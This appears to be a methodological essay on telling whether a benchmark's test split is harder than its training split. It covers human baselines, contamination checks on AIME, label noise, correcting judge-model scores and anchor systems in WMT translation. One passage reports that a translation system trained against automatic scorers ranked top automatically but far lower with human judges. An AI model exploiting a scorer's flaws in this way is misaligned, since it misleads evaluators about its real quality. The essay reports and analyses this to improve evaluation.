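In practice, each person may have time for only some of the items, and an average would then depend on who happened to get which ones. A statistical model can allow for this. The Rasch model, which Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, apply to language tasks, gives each person an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

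chance of a right answer = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. To compare two sets, an analyst can model a test item's difficulty as the average training difficulty, plus a shift δ shared by all test items, plus the item's own deviation. The analyst treats abilities and deviations as random draws and estimates δ with a confidence interval. An interval entirely above zero is evidence that the test items come from a harder source. For a person with a 76.2% chance on a typical training item (θ − b = 1.16), a shift of 0.58 would lower that chance to 64.2%, the same fall as in the ARC study.

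Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) used a similar design in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that systems sort into 1,000 categories, and ImageNetV2 is one of the new test sets on which Recht and colleagues had found that every system scored lower. Five people, all co-authors, practised on 3,000 other images from the original collection, then labelled 1,000 images from each test set, shuffled together. The work took each of them about 36 hours. Because many photographs show more than one object, an answer counted as right if it matched any label the reviewers had accepted for the image.

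| | Original test set | ImageNetV2 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 points |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |
| ResNet50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |

The last three rows are image classifiers, and the scores of all 72 models in the study fell by 5 to 8 points. The drop in each person's score has a standard error of about 1 point, so a drop as large as the models' would have been detectable. FixRes and person D started at almost the same level, but the model's error rate more than doubled on the new images while the person's rose only from 4.3% to 5.2%, so the people's high starting scores don't explain their smaller drops.

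Three of the five people had reviewed labels for both test sets before the experiment, but they waited six months before starting to practise. The other two, D and E, had never seen the test images and got much the same result. All five had practised only on images from the original collection, which, if it had any effect, should have made the new set harder for them.

The new images were therefore about as easy for people as the old ones, but clearly harder for every model. Organisers who relied on the human scores alone would have concluded that the sets were equally difficult and missed a problem that affected every model.

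### Is what is hard for people also hard for machines?

The ImageNet result is an extreme case, but people and models often find different items hard. In the same experiment, all five people got ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got 27 images wrong, and 19 of those showed objects. Only two images were on both lists.

People and systems do find some of the same items hard. *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty* (Lalor, Wu and colleagues, 2017) used answers from about 1,000 online workers to estimate the difficulty of 180 sentence pairs and 134 sentences from film reviews. The workers judged whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, or whether a review sentence was positive. Neural networks were more likely to get an item right if people found it easy. But on the hardest review sentences, two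 of the three kinds of network got worse with more training data.

The 2019 study by Lalor, Wu and Yu directly measured how well people and networks agree on which items are hard. They trained 1,000 networks for each task, varying the amount of data and the number of wrong labels added so that the networks would differ in ability. The rank correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for networks was 0.41 for the sentence pairs and 0.33 for the reviews. With a more complex type of network, it rose to 0.50 and 0.39. Noise in the human data cannot explain these low figures, because difficulties estimated from two halves of the human answers correlated at about 0.99.

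Those networks were far simpler than today's language models, and Lalor and colleagues expected better models to agree more closely with people. Newer results do not show close agreement, although they measure slightly different things. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the results of more than 4,000 language models per dataset. They compared these estimates with school grade, expert ratings, number of solution steps and similar measures. The correlations were inconsistent and mostly weak. For example, the correlation between the number of steps and difficulty for models was 0.49 on one set of maths problems and −0.08 on another.

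Kordi and colleagues conclude that what is difficult for language models differs from what people consider hard. They rely on a question's school grade or the length of its solution, which may be a poor guide to how many people get it right, so their evidence is weaker than a comparison with people's actual results would be. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) uses people's answers to 502 multiple-choice reading questions. It reports a correlation of 0.315 between how often models chose each wrong option and how often people did. But two groups could make different mistakes on the same hard questions, so this correlation doesn't show whether models and people find the same questions hard.

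A correlation of 0.4 between item difficulty for people and for models would greatly limit what human scores can predict. Suppose an unlucky draw makes a test set 12 points harder for people, and item difficulties vary as much for models as for people. The best prediction is then that the set is about 5 points (0.4 × 12) harder for models, so subtracting the full 12 points from a system's train-test gap would overcorrect.

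This calculation works only for differences that arise by chance. When the source has changed, the change may affect people and models very differently, as it did with ImageNetV2. A human study is most informative about a system's gap when there is also some evidence that people and systems find the same items hard. Organisers can check this by comparing human and system results item by item.

### Human results from different years of an exam

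Organisers sometimes get human results without running a study. Students sit a new AIME every year, so their scores can show whether one year's problems were harder than another's. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used this comparison in *MathArena* to look for contamination. The 2024 problems were already online when developers trained many of the models, while the 2025 problems were new.

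They matched the years by rank. Suppose the top 10% of students got at least nine of 15 problems right in 2024, but at least eight in 2025. A model that gets eight right in 2025 should get about nine right in 2024, if the change in difficulty affects it as it affects students. A model that gets many more than nine right in 2024 may have seen those problems before. The method assumes the students were equally strong in both years, much as the ARC study assumes its two groups were equally able.

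Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than the students' results predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. On the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a lesser-known competition, the differences were much smaller. Balunovic and colleagues conclude that AIME 2024 was contaminated for many models.

The differences of 10 to 20 points are weaker evidence than they look, because each year has only 30 AIME problems. For a model that solves about 60% of them, the difference between two years has a standard error of roughly 11 points, even after averaging four answers per problem. The number of models above the line adds less evidence than it seems to, because they were all tested on the same 60 problems, and the 2024 problems may have happened to suit language models. The students' results can correct for this only to the extent that models and students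 find the same problems hard. The 40-point difference is much harder to attribute to luck. The smaller differences on HMMT fit the contamination explanation, although HMMT also has only 30 problems a year.

Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT 2025 problem online. They report that these were mostly easier problems and did not affect the overall results, but any help that models got from the online versions would have raised the 2025 scores and hidden some of the contamination in 2024.

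Adding years would help more than adding students, since each year brings 30 new problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) already lists AIME 2026 among the platform's competitions.

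## Is the test set hard, or are its labels or its automatic scores wrong?

A wrong answer in the key lowers everyone's score and makes the item look hard. People's scores can't reveal the error, because organisers mark people against the same key as the systems. A faulty scoring program can also lower a system's score. To check for either problem, people can label the items again or rate the systems' outputs.

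### How wrong labels lower a score

Suppose each item has two possible answers. A system picks the right one for a share s of the items, and the stored label is right for a share q. The system gets the point when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong, because with only two choices they must then have picked the same wrong answer. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated:

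measured accuracy = sq + (1 − s)(1 − q)

With 89% correct labels, a system that is right 90% of the time scores 80.1% + 1.1%, or about 81%. A perfect system would score 89%. If every training label is right but only 89% of the test labels are, the 90% system's score drops by about 9 points from training to test, although the test items are no harder. In general:

gap caused by labels = (2s − 1) × (q on the training set − q on the test set)

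Noisy labels lower the scores of better systems more. A system that is right 60% of the time would drop by only 2 points, so noisy labels also bring the scores of good and bad systems closer together.

The 90% system is marked wrong on 18.8% of the items. On 9.9% of the items, the system was right and the label was wrong, so more than half of its apparent mistakes are errors in the key.

### Labels in a story-similarity task

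The figure of 89% comes from a competition in which systems read three short plot summaries and decide which of two stories is more like the third. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) describes 200 development items and 400 test items for this part of the task. Both sets come from the same source, so the organisers expect a system's scores on them to differ only by chance. For a system with 70% accuracy, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 4 points.

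Twelve experienced annotators labelled the stories. Two of them agreed on 831 of 1,237 items, or 67%. They also tended to pick whichever story came first, choosing it 58% of the time, so two people with that habit who answered without reading would agree on 51%. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

alpha ≈ (0.672 − 0.513)/(1 − 0.513) ≈ 0.33

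That is low, though the task is subjective. The organisers asked a third person to settle 208 of the 406 disputed items and left out the rest.

From the rate of agreement, Hatzel and colleagues estimated that one annotator gives the right answer 78% of the time. The accuracy of the released labels then follows in three steps:

1. Two independent annotators are both right on 0.78², or 61%, of the items and both wrong on 0.22², or 5%. When they agree, they are therefore right about 93% of the time. Allowing for the habit of picking the first story lowers this to just under 92%.
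2. When two people disagree, the third person's choice decides the label, so it is right 78% of the time.
3. The average over 831 agreed and 208 settled items is 89%.

Hatzel and colleagues call this an upper bound because the calculation treats all items as equally difficult. People presumably disagree more often on difficult items, and a third person would then be right less than 78% of the time.

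The disputed items show how hard it is to tell poor labels from hard items. The submitted systems averaged 60.0% on the 74 disputed items in the test set and 68.1% on the others. The disputed items may be harder, but less accurate labels could also explain most of the gap. Even if systems were equally good on both groups, the difference in label accuracy (78% against 92%) would lower their average on the disputed items to 62.0%. If the disputed labels were only 73% accurate, that would account for the whole gap. Chance could also explain it, since the 8-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points if the systems' results are correlated at 0.6.

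Label errors also affect comparisons between systems and people. The winning system, COGNAC, was probably more accurate than a single annotator, though Hatzel and colleagues consider the two roughly level. COGNAC matched 78% of the released test labels. Annotators are estimated to match the true answers 78% of the time, but a new annotator with that accuracy would match only about 72% of the released labels. By the same formula, COGNAC's score corresponds to an accuracy of about 86%. This estimate is too high if the same details in the stories misled both the annotators and the system.

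### Hard by design

The organisers kept an item only if two commercial language models answered it differently. Without this filter, models had solved the task very well. Exactly one of the two answers matches the label on every item kept, so the answers used for filtering must average 50% accuracy, however good the labels are. The filter made the set harder for language models in general, but it probably also raised the share of ambiguous stories, on which people disagree and labels are less reliable.

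Unlike the test data, the training data was written by language models. They produced 1,900 sets of three stories: an original, a version that closely follows its plot and one only loosely inspired by it. The labels come from the instructions used to generate each story, and the organisers describe no human labelling or disagreement filter for this set. A system could therefore do much better on the training data than on the test because the items are easier, the labels are cleaner or it has learned the style of machine-written plots. The gap between development and test scores is much easier to interpret than the gap between training and test scores.

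Organisers can compare label quality between splits by comparing the share of disputed items in each. In this task, disputed items make up 18.5% of the test set for direct comparison and 21% of the other human-labelled items, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a third person had settled half of the test items but only a tenth of the development items, the test labels would be worse, even though the same people had produced both sets.

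### Checking the labels again

Two teams had people annotate some of the stories again. COGNAC's developers used the organisers' 39 sample items, and the TFB team used 50 items with three annotators. They reported alphas of 0.313 and 0.32, almost the same as the original 0.33. With two annotators and 50 items, alpha has a standard error of about 0.13, so the match is closer than we would expect from studies this small. Still, the results make it unlikely that the original annotators were unusually careless. COGNAC's developers also found that language models agreed with the released labels more often than their own annotators did.

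The organisers rechecked test items that most systems had got wrong and found many ambiguous cases but no clear errors. In one item, foreign agents try to take over Brazil's natural resources by broadcasting subliminal messages. Annotators had to decide whether this is more like a story about terrorists who steal a Soviet missile to attack a peace conference, or one in which Dr Fu Manchu plans to freeze the world's oceans. The label is the Fu Manchu story, which only nine systems chose. Informed readers could reasonably choose either story, so calling the label right or wrong seems pointless. Hatzel and colleagues similarly note that the 89% figure is based on the assumption that every item has a true answer.

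Checking only the items that systems were marked wrong on can bias the result. Every correction gives the system another point, while items on which the system and the label share a mistake go unnoticed. With 89% correct labels, a system that is right 60% of the time would appear to be right 64.4% of the time after such a check. In a fairer check, people label items from both splits in random order, without seeing the stored labels or the systems' answers, and compare the new labels with the old ones afterwards.

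Detecting a difference in label quality this way takes many items. If 5% of the training labels and 11% of the test labels are wrong, organisers would need to check about 320 items in each split to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But if the test set has only 15 items, they can check them all, which is worth doing because one wrong label changes the score by 6.7 points.

### Rating outputs from both splits

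Many tasks have no single right answer. A translation can be good without resembling the stored one, so a correct key doesn't guarantee a fair score. People can find out whether the scoring program treats the two splits alike by rating outputs from both:

1. Run one unchanged system on both splits. If the team fitted it to the training items, use outputs from cross-validation.
2. Draw outputs at random from each split, or take all of them if the split is small.
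3. Remove anything that reveals the split or the automatic score, and shuffle the outputs together.
4. Give every rater outputs from both splits, with the same instructions. Have at least two people rate each output.
5. Compare the human ratings with the automatic scores for the same outputs, separately for each split.

Random selection matters in the second step, although it isn't the most efficient way to rank systems. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (Zouhar, Cui and Sachan, 2025) reports that choosing the most informative items, such as those on which systems' outputs differ most, gave the same ranking with about 70% of the annotations. But these items are not typical of their split, and choosing them could pick harder items from one split than from the other.

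The WMT25 translation competition used several of these precautions. Kocmi and colleagues mixed outputs from different systems in each hour-long rating task and had two people rate almost every passage. Every rater for a language also did the same control task, which makes it possible to see who is strict and who is lenient. The correlation between raters on these control tasks ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. Each rating task contained only one kind of text, such as news or speech. This works for comparing systems, but when comparing splits, one split could end up with the stricter raters.

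The table shows what the results could mean if the samples are large enough to rule out chance.

| Automatic scores | Human ratings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower on the test split | Equal | The program rejects more acceptable outputs on the test split, perhaps because its key is less complete. |
| Lower on the test split | Lower by a similar amount | The system's test outputs really are worse. |
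| Equal | Lower on the test split | The program overlooks faults in the test outputs. |
| Equal | Equal | Neither method shows a difference in quality. |

With 15 test items, the gap in human scores is about as noisy as the gap in automatic scores, because both depend on the same few items. Disagreement between the two scoring methods is easier to establish. If people accept three outputs that the program rejected and agree with it on the other 12, the program has lowered the system's score on this test set by 20 points. A larger sample would be needed only to show that the program is generally too strict.

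Lower human ratings on the test split still don't show whether the items are harder or the system generalises poorly. In the railway example, a system might give worse answers to the test questions because they involve more changes of train, or because it learned routines that work only on the training questions. Rating human-written answers as well, mixed in with the system's, gives some evidence about difficulty. If those also get lower ratings on the test split, either the items are harder or the raters are stricter about that kind of material.

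### An older competition that rated outputs by type

*The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task* (Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues, 2020) combined most of these elements. Systems had to turn facts from a database into English text. Of the 1,779 test items, 490 were about people, places and things that appeared in the training data, 393 were about new ones of a familiar kind (another astronaut, for instance), and 896 belonged to three new categories (films, scientists and musical works). The organisers sampled 54, 37 and 87 items from these three groups, 178 in total, for human rating. Three people rated each text, including the human-written ones.

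A system may score lower on new categories than on familiar ones because it generalises poorly, or because films are harder to write about than airports. The ratings of human-written texts help to distinguish these explanations, as does the group in the middle, because a new astronaut should be about as easy to describe as a familiar one. However, the samples were small for comparing one system across groups. If raters accepted 80% of its texts, the difference in acceptance rates between the 54 familiar items and the 87 from new categories would have a standard error of 7 points.

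The stored texts also differed slightly between the splits. Automatic scores tend to be higher when there are more stored texts to match, but the test items had more of them than the training items (2.9 each, compared with 2.7), so this could hardly explain a drop. The quality of the texts is a more plausible concern. Online workers wrote most of the new test texts, as they had for the original data, but this time the organisers replaced the verification step with a spellchecker, some quality checks and manual corrections.

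### Correcting a score for the program's mistakes

If people rate only a sample of outputs, organisers can use those ratings to correct the automatic score. Let θ be the share of outputs that are really acceptable. The program's sensitivity, a, is its chance of passing an acceptable output, and its specificity, b, is its chance of failing an unacceptable one. The observed pass rate, p, includes acceptable outputs that rightly pass and unacceptable ones that slip through:

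p = aθ + (1 − b)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + b − 1)/(a + b − 1)

Suppose a program passes 80% of acceptable outputs and fails 90% of unacceptable ones. If 66% of a system's outputs pass, the corrected share of acceptable outputs is (0.66 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 80%. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen proposed it for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Von Däniken and colleagues derive it for programs that judge generated text, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it when a language model does the grading.

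The correction makes the score noisier. Write J for a + b − 1, and suppose that people's sample contains m₁ acceptable and m₀ unacceptable outputs. If this sample is independent of the n test outputs, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) assumes, the variance of the corrected score is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + θ²a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²b(1 − b)/m₀]/J²

The three terms come from the choice of test items, the uncertainty in a, and the uncertainty in b. Dividing by J² increases all of them. In the example, J is 0.7, so the variance doubles. For a program that is right 70% of the time on both kinds of output, J is 0.4 and the variance is more than six times as large. The table shows standard errors for the example.

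| Method | 15 test outputs | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rate every test output | 10.3 points | 4.0 points | 0.4 points |
| Corrected score, error rates known exactly | 17.5 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Corrected score, error rates from 50 acceptable and 50 unacceptable outputs | 18.7 | 9.4 | 6.6 |

Having people rate every output is clearly better for a small test set. Correcting even 10,000 automatic scores with 100 human ratings gives a less precise result than having people rate 100 random test outputs. On small sets, the corrected score can also be impossible, such as 110% when 13 of 15 outputs pass. The Bayesian version by von Däniken and colleagues avoids this by considering only values between 0% and 100%.

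Automatic scores are more useful when added to a large sample of human ratings. Von Däniken and colleagues calculate that 2,500 human ratings are enough to detect a difference between two systems as small as 2.7 points. Adding 10,000 scores from a program with 70% accuracy lowers that limit to 2.0 points, which is almost as good as using 5,000 human ratings.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include a judging program's errors in a confidence interval. The program judged whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar. In a sample checked by hand, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then ran a bootstrap over the 82 papers with 10,000 repetitions, each time also drawing new values for the two error rates before correcting for the program's errors. They note that the method assumes the same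 error rates for all 65,704 pairs.

That assumption is risky when comparing splits. Suppose a system's outputs are acceptable 80% of the time on both splits, but the test key lacks some valid answers, as BioASQ's does before experts complete it. The program's sensitivity might then be 80% on the training split and 65% on the test split, giving pass rates of 66% and 54%. If organisers correct both rates with the training split's error rates, they get 80% and 63%, which widens the false gap from 12 points to 17. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same problem in comparisons of models, and warns that the bias can be severe when J is small. Organisers therefore need human ratings from each split to estimate its error rates.

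### When programs and people disagreed at WMT25

For most language pairs, WMT25's automatic ranking combined five scores, two from language models acting as graders and three from programs trained to imitate human ratings. Shy-hunyuan-MT led this ranking for every pair that people later judged except English to Bhojpuri. Human judges scored it close to the best system in some languages and far below the best in others. The scores below are out of 100, and the places include human translators.

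| From English to | Best system, human rating | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human rating | Its place with human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.4 | 88.2 | 2–4 |
| Italian | 79.4 | 78.7 | 1–4 |
| Russian | 83.4 | 80.2 | 2 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 79.9 | 8–12 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 70.3 | 5–6 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 63.2 | 5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 3.2 | 11–16 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the system's training explains the discrepancy. Its developers had rewarded it for high marks from a larger version of one of the five scoring programs, and from a language model using the same grading method as the two used in the automatic ranking. At least some of the other systems that fell in the human ranking had also used such scores, either in training or to choose between candidate translations. The organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* had warned that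 combining several scores would not fully solve this problem, because the scores tend to be correlated.

The Egyptian Arabic scores probably have a different explanation. The two language-model graders gave Shy-hunyuan-MT's translations 75 and 76 out of 100, but people gave them 3.2. Kocmi and colleagues observe that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and that automatic scoring would probably not detect this. A fluent translation into the wrong variety could therefore get a high automatic score.

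A system that has learned to exploit flaws in an automatic scorer may get inflated scores on both the training and test splits, with little or no gap between them. Organisers who collect human ratings of outputs from both splits should therefore check how far the automatic scores are from the human ones, as well as the gaps between splits.

The human ratings had faults too. A translation researcher who examined the Serbian results found made-up words that annotators had not marked and correct passages that they had marked as errors. Some annotators also penalised translations for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, but inconsistently, giving scores from 90 down to 10. The researcher therefore re-rated nine translations of 40 documents.

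The organisers used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human judging. People could correct the ranking only for those systems, so a good system with misleadingly low automatic scores might have been left out. For 2026, WMT planned to have people judge every team's main system, except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic results.

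## What does running the same system on both sets show?

Organisers can also test for a harder set by running one unchanged system, called an anchor system, on both splits. If neither split is familiar to the system, a change in its score has to come from the items, their labels, the scoring or chance. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, and it shows whether the items are harder for machines, which human scores often can't show. The eight untrained systems in the AdMIRe comparison were anchors. Their scores hardly changed between the two English sets but differed by 21 points between the two Portuguese ones.

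A system is unchanged only if its model, prompt, settings and surrounding software all stay the same. A company can update a model it hosts without changing the name, so an open model that the organisers store themselves is a safer anchor.

### When an anchor misleads

An anchor that has learned from one of the sets will do better on it, whichever set is harder. Using a set to guide development has a similar but milder effect. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation model from the AI company Cohere. The developers tracked its progress on the WMT25 test, where an automatic grader gave the final version 81.8 out of 100. On the WMT26 test, which came out after they had finished the model, it got 83.6. These scores make WMT26 look slightly easier, but the comparison is unreliable because the developers had used WMT25 to guide their work, the two averages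 apparently cover different languages, and the grader may have changed.

Anchors also work poorly when their scores are near either end of the scale. Proietti and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* that on WMT24 people almost always scored the best system for each language between 90 and 100 out of 100. Such a system could show that a new set is harder, but its score has almost no room to rise if the set is easier.

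The opposite problem arises with *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors supplied 3,456 inputs that most leading translation systems handle badly. For example, three leading systems used a feminine Czech word for the nurses in "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". A system that fails on nearly every input can't show which half of such a collection is harder. The contributors also chose these inputs because current systems failed on them, so those systems would make the collection look harder than it is for a system that wasn't used to select the inputs.

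Finally, the anchor has to resemble the systems being evaluated, because an old model may fail on problems that newer ones can solve. But an old model is also less likely to have seen the test items, which is why the GSM1k paper, which re-created a school maths test, included older models in its checks.

### One translation system on two years' tests

Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere also used an anchor with human judges, who marked the errors in one system's translations of texts from the WMT24 and WMT26 tests. The table gives the share of segments with at least one major error.

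| Target language | WMT24 | WMT26 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Mexico) | 14.2% | 34.9% | +20.7 |
| Arabic (standard) | 19.7% | 34.9% | +15.2 |
| Japanese | 14.6% | 28.9% | +14.3 |
| German | 22.9% | 37.1% | +14.2 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 6.6% | 17.5% | +10.9 |
| French | 7.6% | 13.9% | +6.3 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 14.4% | 18.1% | +3.7 |
| Italian | 11.9% | 11.5% | −0.4 |
| Korean | 29.9% | 19.3% | −10.6 |
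| Average | 15.8% | 24.0% | +8.2 |

The nine changes have a standard deviation of 9.6 points, which gives their average a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% interval from about 1 to 16. That interval accounts for the choice of languages but not for anything that moved all nine changes together, such as an unlucky choice of texts in one of the years.

Korean is the exception. The annotators for different languages presumably judged translations of the same English texts, so it would be surprising if those texts had become much easier to translate into Korean alone. It seems more likely that the Korean annotators in the WMT24 evaluation were stricter. Kocmi and colleagues warn that the pool of annotators differed slightly between the two evaluations. The evaluations also took place in different months, included different systems alongside the anchor, and used different labels on the rating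 slider. Kocmi and colleagues argue that the slider made little difference to how annotators marked major errors, which is plausible, since annotators mark those in the text itself.

The annotators are a bigger worry. Zouhar and colleagues point out that human scores from separate rating campaigns are not calibrated to each other, so researchers have to re-rate old systems to compare them with a new one. Comparing scores on old and new texts raises the same problem. Organisers could mix 200 segments from each year in one campaign and have two people rate each segment. At the 100.7 seconds per judgement that WMT25 recorded for Italian, this would take about 22 hours per language.

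Segment length could matter too, because a longer segment has more room for an error. If major errors occurred independently and at a constant rate per word, segments that were 60% longer would account for the whole rise:

1 − (1 − 0.158)^1.6 ≈ 0.24

The comparison omits the length and number of the segments. For 2026, WMT also planned to attach instructions to each sample, such as a glossary or a request for a formal style, and to count ignored instructions as translation errors. If Cohere's annotators counted these as errors too, part of the rise would come from the new rule. The anchor's training data may also have included the WMT24 texts, which had been public since 2024. The mix of texts matters as well, since software was considerably easier than the other domains in WMT26.

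The paper discloses that its lead author also organises the WMT competition. Cohere had an interest in the result too, since its new model led the listed systems on WMT26 but came behind DeepL, Google Translate and an earlier Cohere model on an extended version of WMT24. These interests don't make the figures wrong, and a rise in seven of nine languages is reasonable evidence that the WMT26 texts were harder for this system, though the size of the difference is much less certain. The texts may still not be hard in absolute terms, as Zouhar and colleagues describe a typical WMT26 example as easy, with mostly subjective errors.

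The organisers' paper on the competition, listed in the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, is subtitled *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*. This suggests a focus on the new rating method, whereas the 2025 paper's subtitle called for an end to easy test sets. WMT had planned to choose dynamically which outputs people would rate. If the choice favoured texts on which systems differ, average ratings for 2026 would not be comparable with earlier years', even for an unchanged system.

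### Subtracting the anchor's gap

Organisers can use an anchor's gap to estimate how much harder one set is, then subtract that estimate from a new system's gap. If the two railway sets were much larger, chance would hardly matter. An anchor that had seen neither set might then get 70% on the training questions and 50% on the test questions, while a new system, which its team fitted to the training questions, might get 95% and 80%.

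The anchor's score fell by 20 points and the new system's by 15. The new system's score fell 5 points less than expected from the anchor, so there is no sign that fitting inflated its training score.

The same calculation with odds gives the opposite result. The odds of a right answer are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm.

| | Training | Test | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds |
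|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 70% | 50% | 20 | 0.85 |
| New system | 95% | 80% | 15 | 1.56 |
| New system minus anchor | | | −5 | +0.71 |

The anchor's odds fell from 7:3 to 1:1, a factor of 2.33. If the new system's odds of 19:1 had shrunk by the same factor, they would be about 8.1:1, or 89%. It scored only 80%, so it now seems to have lost nine points more than the harder questions can explain.

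Subtracting a fixed amount in log-odds never predicts an impossible score, whereas subtracting 20 points from a system that started at 10% would give −10%. But a harder set may not lower every system's log-odds by the same amount. Shankar and colleagues ran image classifiers on the old and new ImageNet test sets. ResNet50 fell by 8.4 points and FixRes by 5.9, but in log-odds ResNet50 fell by 0.54 and FixRes by 0.90. With ResNet50 as the anchor, FixRes would look more robust in points and less robust in log-odds.

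The simplest remedy is to choose an anchor that starts at about the same score as the new system. If both start at 80%, the one that ends lower has fallen further on either scale. Matching the scores is harder when fitting has inflated the new system's training score, because its real starting point is then unknown. It is better to match the anchor to the new system's cross-validated score.

### How much noise does the anchor remove?

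Small test sets bring back the problem of chance. As in a comparison of two teams on the same items, subtraction cancels the luck that both systems share, but the anchor also adds noise of its own. If every system has the same accuracy, r is the correlation between any two systems' item scores, and k is the number of anchors, then:

standard error after correction = standard error of the gap × √((1 − r)(1 + 1/k))

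AdMIRe has 70 training items and 15 test items. At an accuracy of 75%, the uncorrected gap between scores on the two sets has a standard error of 12.3 points. The table shows what remains after subtracting the anchors' average gap.

| Anchors | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.5 points |
| 5 | 11.3 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| Unlimited | 10.3 | 7.8 | 3.9 |

A single anchor increases the error if its correlation with the new system is below 0.5. Five anchors at a correlation of 0.6 reduce the error by about a third, but the new system would still have to fall by about 17 points more than the anchors for the difference to be significant. Anchors closely related to the new system, such as the model the team started from before fitting, cancel the most noise, which is why comparing CLIP with and without training on AdMIRe was so informative.

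### Putting two tests on one scale

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models, first developed for exams, that estimate how able each test taker is and how hard each item is. *Item Response Theory for NLP* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) treats NLP systems as the test takers. The Rasch model, the one-parameter version of IRT, gives each item its own difficulty, b, and sets the log-odds of a right answer to θ − b, where θ is the system's ability. The log-odds subtraction above is therefore the Rasch model with the added assumption that all the items in a set are equally hard.

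The model's predictions depend only on the difference between a system's ability θ and an item's difficulty b, so adding 1 to every θ and every b changes none of them. When each test is analysed separately, its scale therefore has its own arbitrary zero, usually the average difficulty of its items. Two tests with no systems or items in common can't be compared, because low scores could equally be due to weak systems or hard items.

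One system run on both test sets is enough in principle to connect their scales. Suppose this anchor system has an ability of 0.8 on last year's scale and 0.2 on this year's. The system hasn't changed, so the items must be harder by 0.6 on average this year. Adding 0.6 to every ability and difficulty from this year puts both tests on last year's scale.

Shared items allow the same comparison. If 20 items appear in both tests and are 0.1 harder than last year's average item but 0.4 easier than this year's, this year's average item is 0.5 harder than last year's. The organisers have to keep the 20 items secret between the two tests, whereas to reuse a system they only need to keep a copy of it.

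Running the same system on both sets connects them only weakly when there are few items. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of items and p is the system's accuracy. For 15 items and 75% accuracy, it is 0.60. The 12-point fall in people's scores on the ARC puzzles corresponds to a shift of 0.58, so a comparison based on one anchor system and 15 items could easily miss a difference of that size or show one that doesn't exist.

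Having too few systems makes the estimates of item difficulty unstable in the same way. If ten systems attempt an item and each has a 75% chance of getting it right, the estimate of its difficulty has a standard error of about 0.73. Even if the systems' mistakes are unrelated, all ten get the item right about 6% of the time, and the data then set no lower limit on its difficulty. Programs handle this with a prior that pulls every item's difficulty towards the average, so the estimate depends partly on the prior.

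The tutorial by Lalor and colleagues includes a simulation with ten artificial systems and 1,000 items, of which 800 were easy, 150 moderate and 50 hard. The model put all ten systems in the right order, but its estimates of their abilities ran from −12.1 to 14.2, while the true values ran from −3.5 to 2.5. Part of this stretching is harmless, because the model also estimated how sharply each item separates strong from weak systems, which makes the unit of the scale arbitrary as well as the zero. But rescaling can't correct the distances between systems, because the model stretched some more than others. It put the two weakest systems 4.5 apart when they were really 0.5 apart, and another pair 5.2 apart when they were really 1.4 apart.

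On the 50 hard items, the weakest system and the fourth best both scored 10%. A fifth of the hard items in the simulation were faulty, and any answer to them had a 50% chance of being marked right. A system that got every other hard item wrong would still have an expected score of 10%. So when an anchor scores close to zero, its few points may come mostly from faulty items.

IRT can help find such items. An item that weak systems get right more often than strong ones is worth checking. In a check of SQuAD, a reading test, items with this pattern often had errors in the question or the stored answers. Detecting the pattern requires results from many systems, which most small shared tasks don't have.

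### Predicting difficulty from the text alone

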